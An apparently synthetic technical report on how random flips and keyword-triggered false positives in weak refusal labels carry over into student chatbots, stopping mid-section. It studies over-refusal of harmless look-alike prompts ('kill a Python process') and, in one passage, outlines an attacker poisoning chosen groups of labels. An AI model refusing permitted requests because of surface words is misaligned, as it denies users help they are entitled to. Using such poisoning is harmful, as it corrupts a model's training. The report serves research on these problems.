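# Random errors and keyword-triggered false positives in weak refusal labels

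## What a weak refusal label is and how it can be wrong

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests and answer the rest. The training data includes a large collection of prompts (the messages that users type), each labelled "refuse" or "answer". People can label the prompts by hand, but developers often use something cheaper, such as a small language model, a moderation classifier or a list of forbidden words. Machine-learning researchers call this cheaper source a weak labeller, or sometimes a teacher or supervisor. It is weak because its labels are less accurate than those that the model trained on them, called the student, could learn to produce. A weak refusal label is the "refuse" or "answer" label that a weak labeller gives to a single prompt.

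Weak labellers make mistakes, which end up in the training data. A false positive is a harmless prompt labelled "refuse", and a miss is a harmful prompt labelled "answer". Two labellers can produce the same number of false positives, but one might scatter them randomly over the harmless prompts while the other puts them on every harmless prompt that contains the word "kill". The difference matters if a student model can ignore the random mistakes but learns to refuse harmless prompts that contain "kill".

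The most obvious reason to use weak labels is cost. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out that human safety data takes money and time to collect and becomes outdated whenever the safety guidelines change. Human labellers also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one of the OpenAI experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) similarly cite less reliance on expensive human annotation as a reason to have a weaker model relabel data before a stronger one trains on it.

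Mu and colleagues automatically sorted about 5,900 training prompts into three groups: comply, refuse outright, and decline gently (the response they wanted for users at risk of self-harm). Human labels on the same prompts agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the outright refusals and 96% of the gentle ones. Some of the disagreements may be human errors. The percentages also don't show which prompts the disagreements fell on, which could matter more for the student than how many there were.

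A weak labeller can also train the student by scoring its responses during training, instead of supplying a fixed set of labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and one use of its verdicts as a reward for training a chatbot. In the simplest version, the chatbot earned one point when the guard judged both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and zero otherwise. This setting is related to the one here but differs in that the guard was about the same size as the chatbot and judged responses instead of prompts. In both settings, the labeller's errors become errors in the student's training signal.

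A label is wrong if it doesn't match the prompt's true class, harmful or harmless, which depends on a written policy. Under the example policy of Mu and colleagues, a request to classify a hateful text should be answered even though the text itself is hateful. Differences between policies can look like labeling errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares the labels in a public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with verdicts under another rubric. Many of the disagreements arise because the dataset's annotators tended to accept risky facts that were stated neutrally, while the stricter rubric counted them as help for wrongdoers. The definitions of error below assume one fixed policy, under which every prompt has one true class.

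### What the student gains

A student need not be as bad as its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave that name to the case where a student that learns only from a weak labeller's labels becomes more accurate than the labeller. They also proposed a score for it, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeller's accuracy)

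The ceiling is the accuracy that the same strong model reaches after training on true labels. Suppose the weak labeller is 80% accurate, the ceiling is 96%, and the student trained on weak labels reaches 88%. The student has closed 8 of the 16 points between its labeller and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it matches its labeller, and negative if it does worse than its labeller.

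PGR depends only on how many answers are right. The student in the example still gets 12 prompts wrong, and its PGR would be 0.5 whether those prompts were a mix of different kinds or all harmless questions containing the word "kill". In the second case, the student would be more likely to get a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process wrong.

### The flip probability

We can describe a labeller's errors by the probability that it mislabels each prompt. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) models errors in any two-class task by flipping the true label of an input *x* with a probability that may depend on both *x* and its true class. For refusal labels, this gives two functions. The first, ρ₋(*x*), is the probability that the labeller marks *x* "refuse" when *x* is harmless, and the second, ρ₊(*x*), is the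 probability that it marks *x* "answer" when *x* is harmful. The kinds of error differ only in the shape of these two functions.

With random flips, both functions are constants. For example, an annotator who knows the policy perfectly but hits the wrong key at random on one prompt in twenty is as likely to mislabel "Where can I shoot a good photo?" as "What is the capital of France?", because nothing in the prompt beyond its true class affects the chance of a flip. Noise is usually called symmetric when every label flips at the same rate, and class-conditional when the rate may differ between classes but not within one (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*).

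One-sided flips are random flips that only turn "answer" into "refuse". Here ρ₊ is zero and ρ₋ is a constant above zero, so every error is a false positive. Like keyword errors, these flips mark harmless prompts "refuse", but a harmless prompt's wording doesn't affect whether its label is flipped. Because no errors go the other way, the share of prompts marked "refuse" is larger than the share of harmful prompts.

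Errors are systematic when the flip probability varies with the content of the prompt, so that someone who knew the labeller could predict where it will go wrong. Label-noise researchers call this instance-dependent noise, though Menon and colleagues use that term only for the narrower case in which both classes share one flip function. Harder cases are often more likely to be mislabelled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a clear one. The equivalent for refusal could be a borderline request about medication doses.

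Keyword false positives are systematic in another way. They fall on prompts that a competent reader would find easy to judge, they all err towards "refuse", and a single word predicts them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A labeller that reacts to "shoot" marks both "refuse", which is wrong for the second. A labeller that reacts to "blow up" makes the same mistake with "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?"

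The word "shoot" is a surface cue, a feature of wording or form that, like length or politeness, does not settle whether a request is harmful. A look-alike prompt is a harmless prompt that shares surface cues with harmful ones, and researchers write such prompts on purpose to catch false positives. The best-known collection, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts. The researchers made the counterparts by changing as little of the harmless wording as they could. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in ten ways. Some use a word with two meanings ("execute a plan"), a figure of speech ("kill time") or a harmless target ("kill weeds in my garden"). Others ask for the definition of an alarming word or about something violent in a video game. Röttger and colleagues call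 a model's excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases lexical overfitting.

Surface cues need not sound dangerous. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts of harmful training prompts, because training can tie them to refusal along with the harmful part. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, the triggers include "create a video" and "Can you help me". The label "refuse" is correct here because the prompt as a whole is harmful. A student can therefore end up refusing harmless requests without a single false positive in its training data, so over-refusal alone doesn't show that the student copied a labeling mistake.

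Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and that 100 of the 500 harmless ones contain a word from a list of dangerous-sounding words. Three labellers each make a different kind of error, and each gets about 100 labels wrong. The first flips every label with probability 10%. The second flips only the labels of harmless prompts, with probability 20%. The third marks "refuse" on the 100 harmless prompts that contain a listed word and labels the rest correctly.

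| Labeller | Accuracy | False positives | Chance of "refuse" on a harmless prompt with a listed word | Chance of "refuse" on any other harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 90% | about 50 | 10% | 10% |
| One-sided flips | 90% | about 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Keyword errors | 90% | 100 | 100% | 0% |

The three labellers have the same accuracy, and the second and third have the same number of false positives, but the last two columns distinguish all three. A single wrong label doesn't show which labeller produced it, since a "refuse" on the photo question could have come from any of them. Whether errors are random or systematic depends on how the labeller treats many prompts, so telling which kind a labeller makes requires a batch of look-alike prompts, a batch of ordinary harmless prompts, and the true class of each prompt.

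### A pattern for which student?

When the labeller is a program that always gives the same text the same label, its errors on that text are not random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule's flip probability on any given review is either 0 or 1. The same is true of a list of forbidden words, and of a small language model that always outputs its most likely verdict. If the tired annotator labelled the photo question ten times, most of the labels would be right, whereas the word list would get it wrong all ten times.

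Menon and colleagues, like many others who study label noise, require the flip probabilities to satisfy ρ₊(*x*) + ρ₋(*x*) < 1 for every *x*. Loosely, this means that each prompt's label must still carry some information about its true class. Keyword errors break this condition because, where a keyword rule is wrong, ρ₋ is already 1 and the label carries no such information.

Strictly speaking, a rule or a deterministic model makes only systematic errors. Some of them will still act like random errors for the student, because an error is patterned for a student only if the student can represent the pattern. Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer whenever the number of characters in the prompt is divisible by seven. For a student that doesn't represent character counts internally, these errors behave like random flips at a rate of about one in seven.

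A student trained on labels from Lang and colleagues' review rule can reproduce the rule, including its mistakes, if it receives only word counts, because it can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". A student built on representations of whole sentences has other ways to sort the reviews and need not copy the rule. More generally, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a student that is linear in its labels inherits the parts of a labeller's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, but the idea is still a useful guide.

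This idea makes keyword errors in refusal labels look worrying, because any modern language model can represent whether a prompt contains the word "kill". But it can usually also represent whether the prompt asks for help in hurting someone, which gives the right answer on look-alike prompts. Training on the weak labels could therefore lead the student to rely on either feature. Which one it relies on may depend on how many look-alike prompts the data contains, how long training runs and what the model had learned before.

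### The claim and the evidence for it

This report examines the claim that a strong student tends to average out random flips but learn keyword false positives. The reasoning is that when flips are random and not too common, most prompts that resemble the photo question still have the right label, so the student tends to learn that label. When a word triggers the error, the prompts closest to the photo question in wording have the same wrong label, and "refuse anything with *shoot* in it" fits the training data perfectly. Burns and colleagues worry more generally that a strong model may imitate systematic errors in weak labels when those errors are easy to learn.

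Little of the evidence concerns refusal. It includes theorems about noisy labels and about what student models inherit, as well as experiments in which researchers plant errors of a chosen kind or label data with keyword rules, mostly on tasks such as sorting reviews or images. More closely related work includes tests of safety classifiers on look-alike prompts, studies of how refusal training produces false refusals, and a few weak-to-strong experiments on safety data. A direct test would train the same student model twice on the same refusal data, once with random flips and once with keyword false positives at an equal rate, and compare the results on look-alike prompts. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, so conclusions about refusal labels rest partly on findings from other tasks.

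## Theory of noisy labels: when errors average out

A few lines of algebra show that random flips average out. Suppose there is a group of prompts that the student cannot tell apart and so must treat alike, and let *p* be the share of them that are truly harmful. For questions about killing a frozen computer process, *p* is close to 0. For questions about medication doses, it might be 0.4 if the student misses the details that separate a dangerous request from an innocent one. If the labeller makes no errors, *p* is also the probability that a prompt from the group is labelled "refuse".

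Now suppose that the labeller flips every label with probability *r*. A prompt can end up with the label "refuse" because it is harmful and its label survived, which has probability (1 − r)p, or because it is harmless and its label flipped, which has probability r(1 − p). Adding the two gives

chance of "refuse" = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

At a flip rate of 10%, a group of harmless prompts goes from 0% "refuse" labels to 10%, a group of harmful prompts goes from 100% to 90%, and an evenly mixed group stays at 50%. Flips move the percentages towards 50%, but none crosses it while *r* is below one half. A student that gives each group its most common label therefore gives the same labels as it would have if trained on perfect ones. At a flip rate of exactly one half, every group has 50% "refuse" labels, so the labels carry no information.

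In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) proved that, given enough examples, a learner can ignore random label errors and pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos (2026) shows why in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. If each label is flipped with probability r, where r is below one half, a rule with a true error rate of *e* disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of r + (1 − 2r)e. With 20% flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule that is wrong on 5% of prompts disagrees with 23%, and a rule that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 26%. All three rates are high, but they still rank the rules correctly, and the ranking stays correct even if no available rule is perfect.

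### How many labels it takes

The order is only guaranteed on average. In a finite training set, a bad rule can look better than a good one by luck, and flips make this more likely because they shrink the gap between the two from *e* to (1 − 2r)e. To keep the ranking safe, the training set has to be large enough to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap. The number of examples needed to estimate a rate grows with the inverse square of the precision, so halving the gap quadruples the cost. This gives a sufficient number of labels *m*:

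m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

Here *N* is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate that the developer will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing a rule with a higher error rate. With a million candidate rules, a tolerance of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires about 15,300 labels if none are flipped, 23,900 if 10% are flipped, and 382,000 if 40% are.

These totals are a poor guide to how many refusal labels a large language model needs, because such a model can represent vastly more than a million rules. (For infinite families of rules, a measure of the family's complexity replaces the logarithm.) The factor 1/(1 − 2r)² is more useful. It is about 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%, so moderate random noise takes little extra data to overcome, while noise close to one half takes a great deal.

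Higher flip rates also require more examples within each group. Diochnos analyzes a family of rules that sort inputs into groups and can assign any verdict to each group. The best-fitting rule in this family gives each group its majority label. If a group has nine harmless prompts and the flip rate is 20%, the majority label is wrong about 2% of the time. At a flip rate of 40%, it is wrong about 27% of the time, and the group would need about 100 prompts to bring that back down to 2%. Small groups can get the wrong label even at modest flip rates. If the training data has only three harmless prompts about shooting photographs, and the student treats them as a separate group, a 20% flip rate will make their majority label wrong about 10% of the time. Random errors can therefore teach a student some false refusals where the training data has few similar prompts.

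These results concern the information in the labels, which actual training may not extract. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for very simple families of rules. Real training instead minimises a smooth loss function. Long and Servedio showed, as Menon and colleagues summarise, that linear models trained with a broad class of convex losses can do no better than random guessing on some data, even when the flips are perfectly symmetric. However, Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) show in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* that many common losses, including the logistic loss used for two-class problems, are approximately robust to flips, to a degree that depends on the data. More flexible models also reduce the problem, because a model that can fit the chance of "refuse"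 correctly in every group will also get each group's majority label right.

### Flips in one direction

When the two classes have different flip rates, the midpoint no longer stays put. With ρ₋ as the flip rate for harmless prompts and ρ₊ as the rate for harmful ones, the chance of a "refuse" label is now ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊)p. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, solve for the point where this reaches one half. A student that follows the majority label refuses when

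p > (1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊)

If the two error rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half, as before. If the labeller marks 20% of harmless prompts "refuse" and misses no harmful ones, it is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The student then refuses groups in which between 37.5% and 50% of the prompts are harmful, which it would have answered if it had learned from perfect labels. If the labeller instead marks 50% of harmless prompts "refuse", the cutoff falls to zero and the student refuses everything. A labeller that misses 20% of harmful prompts and never marks a harmless one "refuse" raises the cutoff to 0.625.

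The effect of one-sided flips depends on how many prompts are borderline. A harmless question that the student understands well has *p* near 0, and 20% one-sided flips raise its chance of a "refuse" label only to about 20%. One-sided flips should therefore make a student too cautious about ambiguous requests but still willing to explain how to kill a Python process. Keyword false positives could make it refuse the Python question without making it too cautious about ambiguous requests.

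Natarajan and colleagues also show how to undo the shift. For one-sided flips at 20%, weighting mistakes on "answer" labels by 0.6 and mistakes on "refuse" labels by 0.4 moves the cutoff on *p* back to one half. On a synthetic dataset, their methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted. However, the right weights depend on the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning the weights by cross-validation, but *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, when the rates are unknown, noisy labels alone determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes. In other cases the developer needs outside information, such as a batch of carefully checked prompts.

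A developer worried about misuse may want the model to refuse whenever *p* is above 0.2, instead of one half. Random errors hurt such a cautious system more than the basic theorem suggests, because Menon and colleagues prove that one half is the only cutoff that symmetric flips don't change. With 10% symmetric flips, a student that refuses whenever the chance of a "refuse" label is above 0.2 will refuse whenever *p* is above 0.125. With 20% flips, it will refuse any group that contains even one harmful prompt.

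### Students that sample their replies

A classifier can output the most likely verdict every time, but a chatbot usually draws its reply at random from the probabilities it has learned, so flipped labels affect the two differently.

Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output in the training data. Suppose a share *q* of the labels in a group are "refuse" and the student refuses with probability *s*. Its average loss is −q ln(s) − (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives s = q, so the loss is lowest when the student's refusal probability equals the share of "refuse" labels, including the wrong ones.

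With 10% symmetric flips, such a student gives a clearly harmless prompt a 10% chance of refusal. It never refuses the prompt if it always picks the more likely option, but if it samples, it refuses 10% of the time, as often as its labeller did. The errors therefore average out of the student's most likely answer but remain when it samples. Many chatbots sample at a reduced "temperature", a setting that favours likely outputs. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so refusal odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, and the student refuses the prompt about 1.2% of the time.

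This calculation treats refusal as a single draw. A real refusal spans several words, and later stages of training change the probabilities, so the refusal rate is unlikely to match the flip rate exactly. No published experiment appears to test this match for refusals. Asking a student each harmless question many times can help show which kind of error it has learned. A student that reproduces random flips will refuse occasionally on any topic, while one that has learned a keyword error will repeatedly refuse the same questions.

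### Flips that the student memorises

The majority argument assumes that the student treats many prompts alike. With enough training, a large network can instead learn the label of each prompt separately, including the wrong labels, in which case the errors do not average out.

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to sort news articles into four topics after replacing 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled articles peaked, then fell sharply as BERT memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training at the peak was often enough to avoid the damage. When they did this, even 70% wrong labels lowered accuracy by only about 10%. BERT could tolerate that rate because the wrong labels were spread evenly over the three other topics, so each wrong topic got about 23% of the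 labels and the right one still got 30%. With only two classes, "refuse" and "answer", the right label is the more common one only if fewer than half the labels are wrong.

The researchers found the peak without any correct labels, by checking accuracy on held-out articles whose labels were just as noisy. This works because, by Angluin and Laird's formula, random flips lower the score of every version of the model but preserve the ranking, so the version that agrees best with the noisy held-out labels is also likely to be the most accurate. By the same formula, if 10% of the training labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule agrees with only about 90% of them, so a model that agrees with 99% has learned many of the flips. The researchers also found that labels from word lists did more harm than random flips at much higher rates.

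What the student learned before it saw the noisy labels also affects how much it memorises. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a whole image network to classify photographs with flipped labels, and its accuracy fell steadily as the flip rate rose. Accuracy barely changed when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features from a network pretrained without those labels. Such a classifier has little capacity to memorise individual pictures. Refusal training usually falls between these two cases, because the student starts with good features but the new labels can still change them.

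### Flip rates that depend on the prompt

So far the flip rate has been the same for every prompt in a class, but real labellers make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier is still the same for the noisy labels as for the true ones if each prompt's flip rate is below one half and doesn't depend on whether its true label is harmful or harmless. The rate can be 2% for obvious questions and 45% for difficult ones, because the majority label for each prompt is still correct. Learning gets slower as the worst rates approach one half.

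An average error rate below one half does not guarantee that label errors average out, as Angluin and Laird show with a small example. Items *a* and *b* both belong to the category that the learner is trying to identify. Item *a* makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while item *b* makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule, which includes both items, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate. A rule that wrongly leaves out *a* disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data makes a learner that minimizes disagreements more likely to pick the wrong rule.

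Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues turn this into a general account. For each input they define a relative signal strength, which for two classes is

(chance of "refuse" under noisy labels − 1/2) / (p − 1/2)

and is set to zero wherever the noisy labels and the true ones point to different verdicts. Symmetric flips at rate *r* give every prompt a signal strength of 1 − 2r, so 10% flips leave 0.8 everywhere. Where most of the labels are wrong, the signal strength is zero. Their theorems split the student's extra error into a part that shrinks as the data grows and a part that does not. The permanent part is, at most, the share of inputs where the noisy majority is wrong.

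They also prove that no other training method can do much better in the worst case than fitting the labels as if they were correct. With two classes, any method trained only on the noisy labels has a worst-case error of at least half the share of inputs without signal, which more data cannot remove. It can only get down to half by knowing which inputs those are and guessing on them. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) similarly find that if nothing restricts where the errors fall, the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. Getting below it takes clean samples or strong assumptions about the data, such as that labels flip at random.

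Results on human-labeled data suggest that the average error rate can be a poor guide to how much label errors harm a classifier. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues studied a set of small photographs in which human annotators had mislabeled about 40%. They estimated that a wrong label was the most common one for at most 4% of the pictures. A linear classifier they trained on the uncorrected labels was right on 95.7% of test pictures. The set had ten classes, so the correct label for a picture could be the most common even if most of its labels were wrong, which is impossible when the only labels are "refuse" and "answer".

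Deterministic labellers such as word lists are a problem for this theory, because their flip rate on any single prompt is 0 or 1. Taken literally, the theory then implies that a student flexible enough to treat every prompt separately will copy all of the labeller's errors. But if the student cannot, or does not, separate the mislabelled prompts from a larger group of mostly correctly labelled neighbours, it will learn the majority label for the whole group.

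### The same number of errors in two places

Suppose a training set has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, and 500 of the harmless ones contain a dangerous-sounding word. The labeller gets every harmful prompt right but marks 400 harmless ones "refuse", so its accuracy is 96%. Assume that the student can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and has enough data to find the majority label in each group.

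Suppose first that the 400 errors fall at random. They affect 8% of the harmless prompts, about 40 of the 500 with a dangerous word and about 360 of the other 4,500. Whether or not the student treats the 500 as a separate group, "answer" is the majority label, so the student refuses no harmless prompts. Its accuracy is 100%, compared with the labeller's 96%.

If all 400 errors instead fall on the 500 harmless prompts with a dangerous word, 80% of that group has the wrong label. A student that distinguishes this group from the other harmless prompts refuses all 500. That is 100 more false positives than the labeller produced, and the student's accuracy drops to 95%. If perfect labels would have taken it to 100%, its performance gap recovered is −0.25. If the student does not distinguish the group, it sees 5,000 harmless prompts, 8% of them labelled "refuse", and answers them all.

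Finally, if only 200 errors fall on the same 500 prompts, 40% of the group has the wrong label. These errors are as systematic as the previous ones, since the word still predicts where they fall, but the student answers all 500 prompts whether or not it separates them from other prompts.

| Wrong labels | Share of the 500 with a wrong label | Refused harmless prompts, if the student separates the 500 | Refused harmless prompts, if it does not |
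|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | about 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 400 on the 500 | 80% | 500 | 0 |
| 200 on the 500 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns describe a student that always gives its most likely verdict. A student that samples its verdict instead would refuse about 400 harmless prompts in each of the first two cases, spread thinly over all topics in the first and concentrated on prompts with dangerous words in the second, provided that it separates those harmless prompts from the rest.

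Errors stop averaging out when the wrong label becomes the majority within a group that the student can pick out. In the example, this happens at 251 errors out of 500. The student then makes the labeller's errors worse by extending them to prompts that the labeller got right. Diochnos describes how an attacker could exploit this by flipping just over half of the labels in chosen groups, which would corrupt nearly twice as many predictions as labels flipped. With 400 errors, an attacker could flip 200 labels in each of two separable groups of 399 harmless prompts and make the student refuse all 798.

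When the errors are concentrated, training also pushes the student towards separating the group. Refusing all 500 prompts contradicts 100 labels and answering them all contradicts 400, so learning the dangerous word removes 300 disagreements. If the errors were random, learning the word would add disagreements. For the same reason, a noisy held-out set, which worked well for catching memorised flips, fails here. If its labels have the same keyword errors, a student that refuses all 500 scores better than one that answers them.

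The case with 200 errors assumes that nothing else the student can notice predicts which 200 of the 500 prompts have the wrong label. That might be true of an overcautious annotator who marks "refuse" on 40% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. It is not true of a word list whose only entries are "kill" and "shoot", if those two words account for 200 of the 500 prompts. A student that treats all alarming words alike finds 40% wrong labels and answers every prompt, but a student that distinguishes between the words finds a group of 200 in which every label is wrong, and refuses them all. More capable models can usually draw finer distinctions, so a more capable student could copy errors that a weaker one would average out.

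Greater strength could also help if it leads the student to group "kill a process" with other programming questions, where wrong labels are a small minority. Label-noise theory takes the groups as given and does not predict which groups a trained language model will use. Theories in which the labels come from another model are meant to fill this gap by characterizing which of the labeller's errors the student can represent.

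## Theory of weak-to-strong generalization: which errors are inherited

Label-noise theory is a poor fit for weak labellers that are models or rules because, as Lang and colleagues point out, no random process corrupts their labels. They also show that an earlier theorem about students trained on rule-written labels gives only a weak guarantee. In a simple balanced case where the labeller is wrong on a share α of the prompts it covers, the theorem limits the student's error on those prompts to at most 4α(1 − α), which is 36% for a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time. Because this limit is higher than the labeller's own error rate, it can't explain why students often make fewer mistakes than their labellers.

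Theories written for the weak-to-strong setting drop the random process and look at how the labeller's errors relate to what the student can learn.

### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose the labeller gives each prompt a score between 0 ("answer") and 1 ("refuse"). Let *f* be the true score, *g* the labeller's score and *s* the student's score after training on *g*. The error of one scoring function relative to another is their average squared difference over all prompts. Training picks the function closest to *g* among those the student can produce.

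Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple result about this search. They assume that the student could produce the true function *f* if it had the right labels, and that its set of functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The student *s* is then the point in a convex set that lies nearest to an outside point *g*. The lines from *s* to *g* and from *s* to *f* must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving a little from *s* towards *f* would bring the student closer to *g*. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distances then satisfy

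error of *s* against the truth ≤ error of *g* against the truth − error of *s* against *g*

Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit. It measures how far the trained student's predictions differ from its training labels, and the student's error is lower than its labeller's by at least that amount. A student that reproduces its labels perfectly has no misfit and therefore no gain. If the student can only approximate the true function, or trains on a limited number of labels, the result still holds with extra error terms that shrink with better student features and more data. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

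Li and Cai restate this as an exact identity that shows which errors survive. Write the labeller's score as *g* = *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. If the student's functions form a linear space, *e* splits into a part that the student can represent, *e*ᵢₙ, and a part at right angles to everything it can represent, *e*ₒᵤₜ. Training on *g* gives the same result as training on *f* and on *e* separately and adding the two. Training on *f* leaves an error A, which is the floor that the student would hit even with perfect labels. Training on *e* reproduces *e*ᵢₙ and drops *e*ₒᵤₜ. These two mistakes are also at right angles, so their squares add up:

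student's error = A + ‖*e*ᵢₙ‖²

labeller's error = ‖*e*ᵢₙ‖² + ‖*e*ₒᵤₜ‖²

The double bars stand for size, so ‖*e*ᵢₙ‖² is the average squared value of the representable part. Subtracting one line from the other gives a gain of ‖*e*ₒᵤₜ‖² − A. The student has lower error than its teacher if the errors it filters out are larger than the errors it would have made on its own.

Li and Cai give an example with two possible worlds. In both, the labeller's average squared error is 5, made up of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the lowest error the student could reach is 2. In the first world, the student can represent only the direction with the small error, so its error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the labeller's. In the second, it can represent only the direction with the large error, so its error is 2 + 4 = 6, higher than the labeller's. The performance gap recovered, computed on these errors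 instead of on accuracy, is about 0.67 in the first world and −0.33 in the second.

### A worked example with one keyword

Consider 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A word from a list appears in 500 of the harmless prompts and 2,500 of the harmful ones. The labeller marks "refuse" on every harmful prompt and on the 500 harmless prompts that contain a listed word. Its error is 1 on those 500 harmless prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average squared error is 0.05.

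We can train three students on these labels with squared loss. Each has a feature that is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, so each would learn to classify every prompt correctly if the labels were correct. The students differ in what else they can represent. A student refuses a prompt if its score for that prompt is above 0.5.

| What the student can represent | Error inherited, out of 0.05 | Score on the 500 mislabelled prompts | Verdict on them |
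|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.005 | 0.10 | answer |
| Harm and the listed words, as separate features | 0.017 | 0.34 | answer |
| Harm, the listed words and their combination | 0.050 | 1.00 | refuse |

The student that can represent only harm has to give every harmless prompt the same score. The best-fitting score is the average label for those prompts, which is 500/5,000, or 0.10. This student inherits a tenth of the labeller's error and refuses no harmless prompts, because 0.10 is well below the cutoff. The student that can also represent "harmless but contains a listed word" fits every label, including the 500 wrong ones.

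If the labeller had instead mislabelled 500 harmless prompts at random, its error would still be 0.05. Given enough data, though, all three students would inherit an error of only 0.005 and answer every harmless prompt, because none of their features would predict which prompts had the wrong label. Random errors therefore average out for all three students, but whether the keyword errors are inherited depends on the student.

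The student in the middle row can represent the word but gives it little weight. Adding weight to the word raises the scores of the 500 mislabelled prompts towards their label of 1, but it also pushes the scores of the 2,500 harmful prompts with a listed word above 1, and squared loss penalises scores that overshoot. These two effects balance at a weight of about 0.26.

Classifiers more often train with cross-entropy loss, which doesn't penalise overshooting. A student trained with it can fit all 10,000 labels by putting large positive weights on harm and on the listed words, and adding a large negative constant. It then refuses all 500 harmless prompts with a listed word. Changing the loss therefore changes which prompts the student refuses, even with the same features and labels.

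Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the link between misfit and gain to other losses, including cross-entropy. When the student's set of functions isn't convex, they prove a similar result for weighted averages of *k* student models, with an extra error term that vanishes as *k* grows. Because their result ties the gain to the misfit, it doesn't imply a substantial gain for the student in the example, whose misfit under cross-entropy is close to zero.

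Measuring a student's misfit, or how often it disagrees with its labels, requires no true labels. Li and Cai show that misfit can fail to indicate the student's gain over its labeller when the student's features can't express the whole truth. They construct two cases with the same labeller scores and the same trained-student scores. In one, the student beats its labeller by 3, and in the other it does worse by 1. Without some true labels, no method can tell the two cases apart, however many unlabelled inputs it has. The number of true labels needed to tell whether the student has gained grows with the inverse square of the size of the gain or loss.

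The labeller's accuracy is also a weak guide to how good its student will be. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between labeller accuracy and student quality was 0.70 when the labeller's errors fell evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often real labellers show this effect.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Misfit theory depends on what the student can represent. Lang and colleagues consider how copying a wrong label affects the student's other predictions. If the student treats similar prompts alike, copying a wrong label makes it wrong on those prompts too. If many of them are labeled correctly, a student trained to agree with as many labels as possible does better by correcting the mistake.

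In this theory, each prompt has a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases or all prompts within some distance of it in a model's internal representation. A student is robust at a prompt if it gives the prompt and its neighbours the same verdict. Within one true class, such as the harmless prompts, α is the share that the labeller gets wrong, which must be below one half.

The key condition is expansion. Expansion with factor *c* means that whenever the student is robust and right on a large enough share *u* of the correctly labelled prompts, the neighbours of those prompts include more than a share *cu* of the wrongly labelled ones. Since the student treats neighbours alike, it also gets those wrongly labelled prompts right. With *c* = 0.9, a student that is robust and right on all the correctly labelled prompts also corrects more than 90% of the labeller's mistakes.

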